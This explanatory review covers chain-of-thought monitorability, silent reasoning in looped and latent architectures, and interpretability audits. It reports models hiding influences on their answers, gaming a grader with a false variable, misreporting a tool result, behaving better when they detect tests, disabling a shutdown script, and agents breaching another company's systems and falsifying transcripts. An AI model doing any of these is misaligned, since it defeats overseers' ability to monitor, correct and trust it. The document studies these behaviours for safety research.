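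BonaFide's labels have a firmer basis because its creators planted a known influence, a misleading hint. According to the VERITAS paper, the benchmark keeps only chains that end in the hinted answer and labels a chain unfaithful if it omits the hint or credits the answer to an invented source. The hint is one likely cause of the answer, but the label still depends on what the text mentions, so Zaman and Srivastava's objection to hint tests applies here too.

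These labels also make the judge's poor results on BonaFide hard to interpret. The researchers asked the judge whether the chain disclosed the hint's influence, which a careful reader should usually be able to tell from the text. The judge scored 0.58 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.43 with Llama 3.1 8B. These scores probably reflect the weakness of such small judges more than any advantage of looking inside the model.

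The mix of labels affects accuracy too. In BonaFide, 87.5% of the chains are unfaithful, so a detector that always answered "unfaithful" would be right 87.5% of the time. The VERITAS researchers avoid this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, but Shen and colleagues report ordinary accuracy. Across all of *FaithCoT-Bench*, 68% of the logic chains and 77% of the algebra chains are faithful, so always answering "faithful" would roughly match CIE-Scorer's 69% and 77%. That strategy would have an F1 score of zero for finding unfaithful chains, though, while CIE-Scorer's scores range from 61 to 80, so CIE-Scorer must be doing more than always answering "faithful". The mix may also differ for the Llama chains it was tested on.

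Methods that measure the same property should produce correlated scores. In a small comparison with Llama 3.1 8B on logic questions, Wang and colleagues found that Δp had a correlation of only about 0.10 with tests that cut or alter the text, 0.25 with a method that makes the model forget individual steps, and 0.30 with CIE-Scorer's distance. They regard these low values as expected, since each method tests something different. But a larger CIE-Scorer distance is supposed to mean less faithful reasoning, and a larger Δp more faithful reasoning. Unless the researchers reversed one scale before comparing them, the positive correlation means that the two methods tend to disagree about which chains are faithful.

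When researchers changed the user's suggestion in the cosine problem, the intermediate step changed with it. This established that the written derivation was misleading, which makes it a better label than one based on someone's impression of the text. A benchmark with many such pairs of prompts would give detectors a harder and more meaningful test, although it would cover only the kinds of influence that researchers know how to plant.

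## How much reasoning do models do without writing it down?

A chain of thought contains at most the reasoning that the model writes down. On easy questions this can be very little, as in the exam questions where a probe predicted the answer before the model had written anything. A model has less choice about writing down its reasoning on harder questions, because a forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.

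### Why long calculations end up in text

In a standard transformer, each layer reads only what earlier layers have computed, at its own position or at earlier ones. Information can't go from a late layer back to an early one except through the written token. The model picks a token after the last layer, and that token becomes input to the first layer on the next pass.

Suppose a model with 32 layers has to look up a series of entries in a table, where each entry names the next. If each lookup takes two layers (an invented figure), the model can make at most 16 lookups in one pass, however long the prompt is. If it writes down each entry, every new lookup starts with all 32 layers available, and the model can make as many lookups as the length of the text allows.

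The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. A transformer processes all the positions of a prompt in parallel, so it can do a lot of independent work in one pass. The limit may also explain why rows of dots didn't help in Lanham and colleagues' test, since the dots added positions but no layers.

Opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of steps that a model can carry out without putting anything into words. Counting layers gives only a rough estimate, since some layers do more than others. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a more exact measure, which developers can calculate before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment settings. Redwood recommends using it alongside behavioural tests. Opaque serial depth limits what a model could do silently, but how much a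 model actually does also depends on training.

### When the task forces a model to write

Two groups tested whether this limit matters in practice. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that merely justifies an answer from reasoning that the model needs in order to reach it. When the researchers replaced simple hints with hints that took several steps to use, the models wrote out those steps, where a monitor could see them. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly reported that models nearly always revealed that they had used a clue if it was too complex to use without writing.

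This helps to explain the low scores in earlier hint tests. A model can copy an answer a professor suggested without any calculation, so it does not need to write about the professor. Those scores are therefore a poor guide to how much a monitor would see on a long task, but they remain relevant to any behaviour simple enough for a model to carry out in a single pass.

Also in 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues), which described the readable chain of thought as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They argued that monitoring it works because models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks and tend to do so on easier ones too. Either could change if training made the text less readable or rewarded it for looking harmless, or if new architectures let models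 reason at length in their activations. The researchers urged developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and deploy models.

### Measuring what a monitor can see

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. The main comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model from July.

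In each test, Astra or Sol performs a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds of question:

- If researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, did the change influence the answer?
- If a problem has only a few valid solutions, which steps did the model take?
- Does the output have a property that researchers can check, such as exploiting a flaw in how a coding task is scored?

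The score, called g-mean², combines the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, with the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of innocent cases that it clears:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores about 0.25.

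| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop occurs because Astra writes less. Its chains are shorter, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, where the difference in length is large, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every test.

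Length doesn't fully explain the difference in scores. Chains of equal length scored nearly the same in several tests, but in a test on destructive actions and another on patients' opinions, Astra's long chains were still harder to monitor than Sol's. The change the researchers introduced shifted Astra's answers, while the chain gave what looked like an independent reason. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern with a professor's hint, so reading more of the text wouldn't necessarily reveal the influence.

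Astra scores better than Sol when the monitor reads only actions and answers, and part of that difference is a real improvement. In two tests, Astra's final answers mentioned the relevant influence more often. In two others, the difference came mostly from the monitor misjudging Sol. In another, both models tried to conceal a violation, and Astra was worse at concealing it. Some individual results are also fragile, because OpenAI counts a test of output properties as reliable with as few as three positive cases.

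OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leaves out important evidence by attributing the finding to tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. The system card describes such tests, but the results above come from tests in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything.

### Control over the written text

OpenAI also measures how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing it in lowercase. If a model can shape this text at will, the text is weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer. Long chains are harder to control, so the fairest comparison uses chains of similar length. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

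For one test question, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and was instructed not to reason about the question. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly. The recall happened entirely inside the model, so tracing the sentences it wrote would reveal nothing about how it reached the answer.

This ability seems to have limits. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task in unrelated text. A monitor should therefore still detect some of the reasoning when a task requires written steps, but fewer tasks now require them.

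OpenAI doesn't know why control increased so much. It rose during reinforcement learning, although the company is fairly confident that no significant part of the training graded the chains of thought directly. It also rose along with the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning.

### What a model can do with no text at all

Researchers can measure how much reasoning a model does without writing it down by making it answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks, many of them heavy on reasoning. It reports the result as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

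On the same set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on maths alone, and according to OpenAI's system card, the institute's results suggest roughly a tenfold increase. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra improved most on tasks that require sequential steps, such as following a chain of lookups.

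The range is wide because Astra solves nearly all the tasks, leaving few failures to estimate the limit of its ability. A time horizon also doesn't measure the number of reasoning steps. A model may be able to recall or compute in parallel something that takes a person half an hour. Yet Astra still fails some questions with several linked steps that would take a person far less time.

Redwood Research also warns that the estimate measures how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, not how much it does, since some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The estimate could also be too low, because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately and may be bad at it.

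Anthropic's models show the same trend. The company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 finds the model much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. The system card's comparison with earlier Claude models can't be converted into minutes, so it doesn't show whether Mythos or Astra can do more reasoning without writing it down.

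### Running the same layers again

Some architectures let a model take more steps before it writes a token. In a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, the output of a group of layers goes back into the same group for another round. If *a* layers run once at the start, *b* layers run *r* times and *c* layers run once at the end, then

effective depth = a + r × b + c

The small model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its stack of 22 layers twice, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. This gives it an effective depth of 44 layers without extra weights. Between the two rounds, it passes on residual stream vectors instead of words.

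Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used this technique. Its use was apparently limited. According to Fortune (2026), it covered a portion of the architecture and reduced the computing power needed for each prompt. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, describes the reactions. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was "extremely concerned", though he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, feared that developers would scale up the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of the company's research.

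Raschka considers much of the alarm to be hype, since looping is just a way to reuse layers. He has a point when the number of loops is small, because a 22-layer stack that runs twice allows no more sequential steps than an ordinary 44-layer model. Astra's opaque serial depth is reportedly within a factor of two of earlier models', which would be a modest change.

But a developer can change the number of rounds, *r*, much more easily than the number of layers. For example, a hypothetical model with 10 layers before the loop, 20 inside it and 10 after it has an effective depth of 60 with two rounds and 180 with eight. Greenblatt makes this objection in a comment quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, writing that OpenAI's statement about depth is consistent with a "dial" that happens to be set low. Whether more rounds would help depends on how the model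 was trained. One 3.5-billion-parameter model does improve when it runs more rounds than usual.

The formula can also understate the depth, because it assumes that each round uses only the results of the matching round at earlier tokens. Some designs save memory by letting an early round use the results of later rounds at previous tokens. Information can then pass from a late round back to an early one without being written out as a word, so the sequence of unwritten steps can grow with every token.

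It isn't clear how much of Astra's ability to reason silently comes from looping. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increase in control over the chain of thought, but that claim is only about control. Doubling the depth also seems too small a change to explain a tenfold longer time horizon. Looping may also help by giving the model a second chance to use facts stored in its early layers. In an ordinary model, if a question needs two facts and the model finds the first in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that hold the second.

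### Replacing words with vectors

A latent chain of thought goes further than looping, because the intermediate steps produce no text. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds its final-layer vector back in as the next input, in place of a written token. CODI, a related method, trains a model to give the right answer while matching some of the internal states of another model that writes out its reasoning.

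A vector can hold much more information than a token. Choosing one token from the 128,256 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. A model won't use all of that capacity, but it can represent several possible answers at once, where a written sentence would usually give only one.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested what these vectors do by setting one step's vector to zero, letting the later steps continue from there, and counting how often the final answer changed. They used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with six latent steps. For several of the models, the answer changed on 10–20% or more of school maths problems, while the rate on common-sense questions was mostly below 10%.

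The effect of removing a latent step depended on which step it was, and in several cases a middle step mattered most. Larger models changed their answers less often, perhaps because they needed the latent steps less or because the other steps made up for the missing one. Some answers may also have changed because replacing a step with zeros gave the model an unnatural input that disrupted it.

In another test, the researchers stopped the latent reasoning after step *k* and asked for an answer. They plotted S(k), the share of questions that the model had answered correctly at step *k* or any earlier step. Common-sense questions levelled off after a few steps, while maths problems often continued to improve up to the sixth. However, S(k) can never fall, because a question still counts as solved if the model later switches to a wrong answer. On questions with five options, a model that guessed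 at random, independently at each step, would reach 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, by the sixth step. A real model's guesses at successive steps are not independent, but the measure still makes early correct answers look more stable than they are.

Li and colleagues also graphed how the steps influence one another. They changed step *t* and measured, by KL divergence, how much this altered the model's predictions for the correct answer at a later step *s*. In models that write out their reasoning, the strongest influence usually ran from each step to the next. In latent models it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early step to the last. So even if all six vectors were translated into words, it would be wrong to read them as an argument in which each step follows from the one before.

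The models also began to favour an answer in their output before their internal representations had settled on it. An early readout from a latent chain may therefore show a tentative answer that later steps can still change, as with the Python question in *Reasoning Theater*.

### What tracing would involve

A looped model still writes text, so all the methods for tracing a chain of thought would work on it, but they would cover less of the reasoning if the model did more between tokens. A fully latent chain has no text, which makes it harder to trace. Researchers could still cut it short or change a step, as Li and colleagues did, but they couldn't have a judge read it, check it for mentions of a hint or paraphrase it. Resampling would also need a new form, because a latent step is normally determined by the previous steps rather than chosen at random from possible sentences.

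Circuit tracing doesn't depend on written reasoning, but it would take more computation on a looped model. Researchers would have to treat each round of the loop as a separate set of layers, so a feature inside the loop could appear in the graph once per round. The weights are the same in every round, but the activations may differ, so a transcoder trained on the first round might reconstruct the second badly. Reconstruction errors, already a serious problem in models without loops, could build up over more layers.

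Latent steps would, though, remove the need for a separate attribution graph for each token of written reasoning. Each step passes its vector, including the features in it, straight to the next, so a single graph could in principle trace an influence through all six steps.

Methods that translate activations into words would probably matter most, and OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. Claude appears to hold unstated steps in the J-space, which suggests that some silent reasoning is readable. For a looped model, researchers would need to calculate a separate Jacobian for each round, since the same layer is further from the output in the first round than in the last. Coconut's vectors come from the final layer, so even the logit lens could produce a list of words from them. But training has adapted these vectors to serve as inputs to the next step,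 and the words they resemble may not be what that step uses. To check, researchers would have to swap the contents of a vector and see whether the answer changed to match, as they did with "spider" and "ant".

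## Have these methods helped find faults in real models?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in sentences. In one case, the descriptions led researchers to a fault in the training data that they could confirm without the NLA.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user's message mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the cause. The NLA descriptions already referred to Russian before the model reached that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

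Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then studied five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language, and searched the NLA descriptions for names of languages. The language the model eventually replied in appeared persistently, starting well before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. NLAs often invent details, but random invention wouldn't produce this pattern. The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a native speaker of another language.

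This suggested that someone might have translated training prompts into English but left the matching replies in the original language. Training on such pairs would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues and answer in it. Anthropic later found training examples of this kind. They are good evidence because they exist whether or not the NLA descriptions are accurate. Retraining the model without them would test more directly whether they caused the fault.

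### A tool result that the model ignored

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model later attended to its own answer more strongly than to the tool's.

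The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of the arithmetic but can't show whether the model intended to deceive, which matters more for safety.

The same question arose in the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a programming task without macros, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead the grader, a motive the model never wrote down. Anyone who read the script could have spotted the false variable, so the NLA added only the motive, which is harder to verify.

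### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about a test. But an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured such suspicion by picking 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and having the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers flagged the transcript if at least one did. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

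This method flagged 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of software problems, according to Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026). The technology website Noqta reports about 16% for tests in which a coding assistant might do something destructive. By contrast, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the method flagged two, and in both the user was designing evaluations.

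The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

The researchers then checked whether their measure changed when it should. They steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. They also made the prompts in 11 evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure did not rise in any of these, although several decreases were small enough to be noise.

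These checks show that the measure is related to suspicion, but its percentages don't measure how often the model suspects it is being tested. One description is enough to flag a transcript, so the chance of a false flag grows with the number of tokens checked. If the NLA and the judge wrongly reported suspicion for one token in 1,000, they would flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing (1 − 0.999⁵⁰, with 50 tokens checked per transcript).

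Random sampling can also miss a suspicion that appears only briefly. If it appeared at 20 of 4,000 tokens, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those 20 only about 22% of the time. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a judge that read the model's text. Sampling probably isn't the only reason, because the NLA failed to report suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model had written about it.

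The wording of the descriptions is another reason for caution. Dubach points out that they sound like an inner monologue partly because the NLA began by imitating another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking.

### Investigating a model with a known fault

Nobody knows in advance which faults an audit of an ordinary model should find, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Its training text included made-up documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide what it was doing.

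An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

According to Noqta, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the baselines. The agents with an NLA could succeed without searching the training data, and the NLA's own training text included none of the documents about the Oxford study. In earlier work on the same model, agents with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had succeeded only when researchers trained the SAE on those documents. In the new experiment, an SAE trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably help the agents.

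The NLA probably did well because it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. This is a legitimate advantage, since an auditor with access to a model's weights could do the same. But the result may depend partly on what the NLA retained from the misaligned model's training, not only on what it extracts from an activation.

The researchers also chose the layer using earlier work that had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned the individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The grading may also have helped, because the researchers revised an earlier set of rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals.

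A much simpler method, searching the training data, worked well when agents had only the text from the first stage of training. They often typed "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no further advantage. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there. NLAs helped these agents connect the odd habits to a common cause, but did little to help them find more of the habits.

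### Hidden words and hidden behaviour

The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, has also revealed reactions missing from a model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the readouts in Anthropic's alignment tests included words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic", even when the model wrote nothing explicit about them.

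The readouts sometimes also contained "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. This is better evidence than the words alone because it shows that the recognition affected the model's behaviour.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic had obtained a similar result with a simpler method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a single vector representing awareness of being tested. The model had scored perfectly partly because it could recognise tests.

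The J-lens also gave clues about two deliberately misaligned models. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. The researchers already knew what was wrong with both models, so these examples don't show how often an auditor would notice such words without knowing what to look for.

In one experiment, the researchers used the same idea to improve a model's behaviour. They trained it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readouts. Removing the representations of those words largely undid the improvement.

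### Predicting errors in code

Outside audits, researchers have used attribution graphs to predict whether a model's code is correct. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2 2B solve programming problems in three languages and had GPT-4o label each line of code as right or wrong. For every line, they built an attribution graph and reduced it to numbers such as how many features were active, how densely they were connected and how much influence came from error nodes. They then trained a classifier to find the wrong lines from these numbers alone, without using the features' names.

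The table gives the area under the ROC curve, as a percentage. This is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong line as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing would score 50.

| Language tested | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9 | 53.2–55.4 | 51.4 |
| Java | 68.1 | 58.7–62.2 | 57.5 |
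| C++ | 72.2 | 57.1–59.3 | 59.1 |

Within one language, CodeCircuit did much better than the baselines, and its score for Python rose to nearly 92 on longer programs. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained it on one language and tested it on another. He and colleagues call this transfer robust, but they compare it only with the model's confidence in its chosen tokens. The gain over the best baseline for each language was small, and the classifier trained on Python did worse than the best baseline on C++.

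The baselines were also at a disadvantage because they apply fixed formulas to the model's probabilities or activations and don't learn from the labels. A simple probe trained on the same labelled lines would be a fairer comparison. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that detecting these errors requires a graph. The labels may also contain GPT-4o's own mistakes, which running the code against tests could have exposed.

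The detector isn't yet accurate enough to use alone. If it were set to catch 95% of the wrong lines in Python, it would also flag about 78% of the correct ones.

Unlike most error detectors, a graph can help researchers find a repair. In one binary search program, Gemma wrote "high = mid" where the program needed "high = mid - 1", an error that can make it loop forever. The researchers traced the error to a feature they interpreted as a tendency toward "greedy matching". When they suppressed this feature, the model wrote the correct line. This single example doesn't show how often such repairs work or would damage correct code.

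### What the tools cost

Anthropic estimated in a March 2025 post on tracing a model's thoughts that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits shown in an attribution graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Each useful finding probably takes longer, since only about a quarter of the prompts in the main study gave a satisfying insight.

Researchers must first train the transcoders, which takes much more compute as models grow. Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for two Gemma models imply that a model about four times as large needs 18 times the compute. Researchers can then reuse the transcoders for any number of prompts.

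Using an NLA to read activations takes a lot of compute, as does training one. At about 500 tokens per description, covering every token in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating five million tokens. Sampling 50 activations reduces this to 25,000 but can miss brief signs of trouble. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token during a large model's training.

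A linear probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation, so a developer could run it on every token. But someone has to decide beforehand what the probe should detect. An NLA is more useful when investigators have a strange transcript and no good guess about its cause.

### Google DeepMind's doubts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes did better and needed much less computation, and the team cut back its basic research on SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data.

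These studies tested whether splitting activations into readable features gives researchers more reliable ways to detect concepts. They didn't test attribution graphs, but circuit tracing depends on similar features.

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to what it called "pragmatic interpretability". Google DeepMind gave three reasons:

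- More capable models had made new questions possible to test.
- Ambitious reverse-engineering, by the team and by others, had made disappointing progress.
- Most existing techniques struggled with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

Nanda and colleagues now measure progress with "proxy tasks", such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They regret spending much of 2024 on making SAEs more accurate and sparse without knowing how accurate an SAE had to be to become useful. They still value SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but they recommend building a dedicated dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

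The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, which may be reading the chain of thought. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers tested this explanation without examining any activations. They stated that shutdown had absolute priority, and the model then always complied.

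Investigators also relied on text after a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators couldn't query the main model involved.

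OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so written reasoning can give early warning of an attack but be an unreliable record of it afterwards. Activations recorded at the time would have given investigators a separate source of evidence, although nobody has shown that current tools could be used to interpret activations from such a long episode.

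### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed circuit tracing, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

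Chains of thought are becoming less informative, so it is more urgent to monitor activations for misalignment that a model doesn't express. Recent models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic also wants to anticipate how its training will shape the alignment of future models, and it continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise.

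Jack Lindsey puts more emphasis on urgent new problems, while DeepMind's team also stressed disappointing results. Their methods also differ somewhat. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team tends to explore a strange behaviour freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, while DeepMind's team advises most researchers to limit the time they spend on such exploration.

### The case for the ambitious programme

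Cammarata argues that researchers using SAEs and transcoders have been studying the wrong units, and that a model's own neurons are already readable enough to study directly. If he is right, slow progress with those tools is weaker evidence of limits to full understanding. AI agents could then run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale that human researchers couldn't manage, making the ambitious programme more practical just as the two largest teams have moved away from it. But describing individual neurons is still far from explaining a whole answer.

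Others defend basic research that has no clear route to an application. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that demanding an application within ten years discourages important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and want part of the field to continue it, but they think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it.

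*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers judge tools only by practical scores, they may keep tools that don't increase anyone's understanding. It gives NLAs as an example, because their descriptions may be false and can't be traced to specific parts of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The Russian replies show that such a tool can still be useful when it leads to something researchers can check, such as a set of faulty training examples. It is less useful for deciding whether Opus 4.6 meant to deceive the user about the tool result, because no training example would settle that. Researchers would need to know how the model went from noticing the discrepancy to deciding not to mention it, which is the kind of explanation the ambitious programme was meant to provide.
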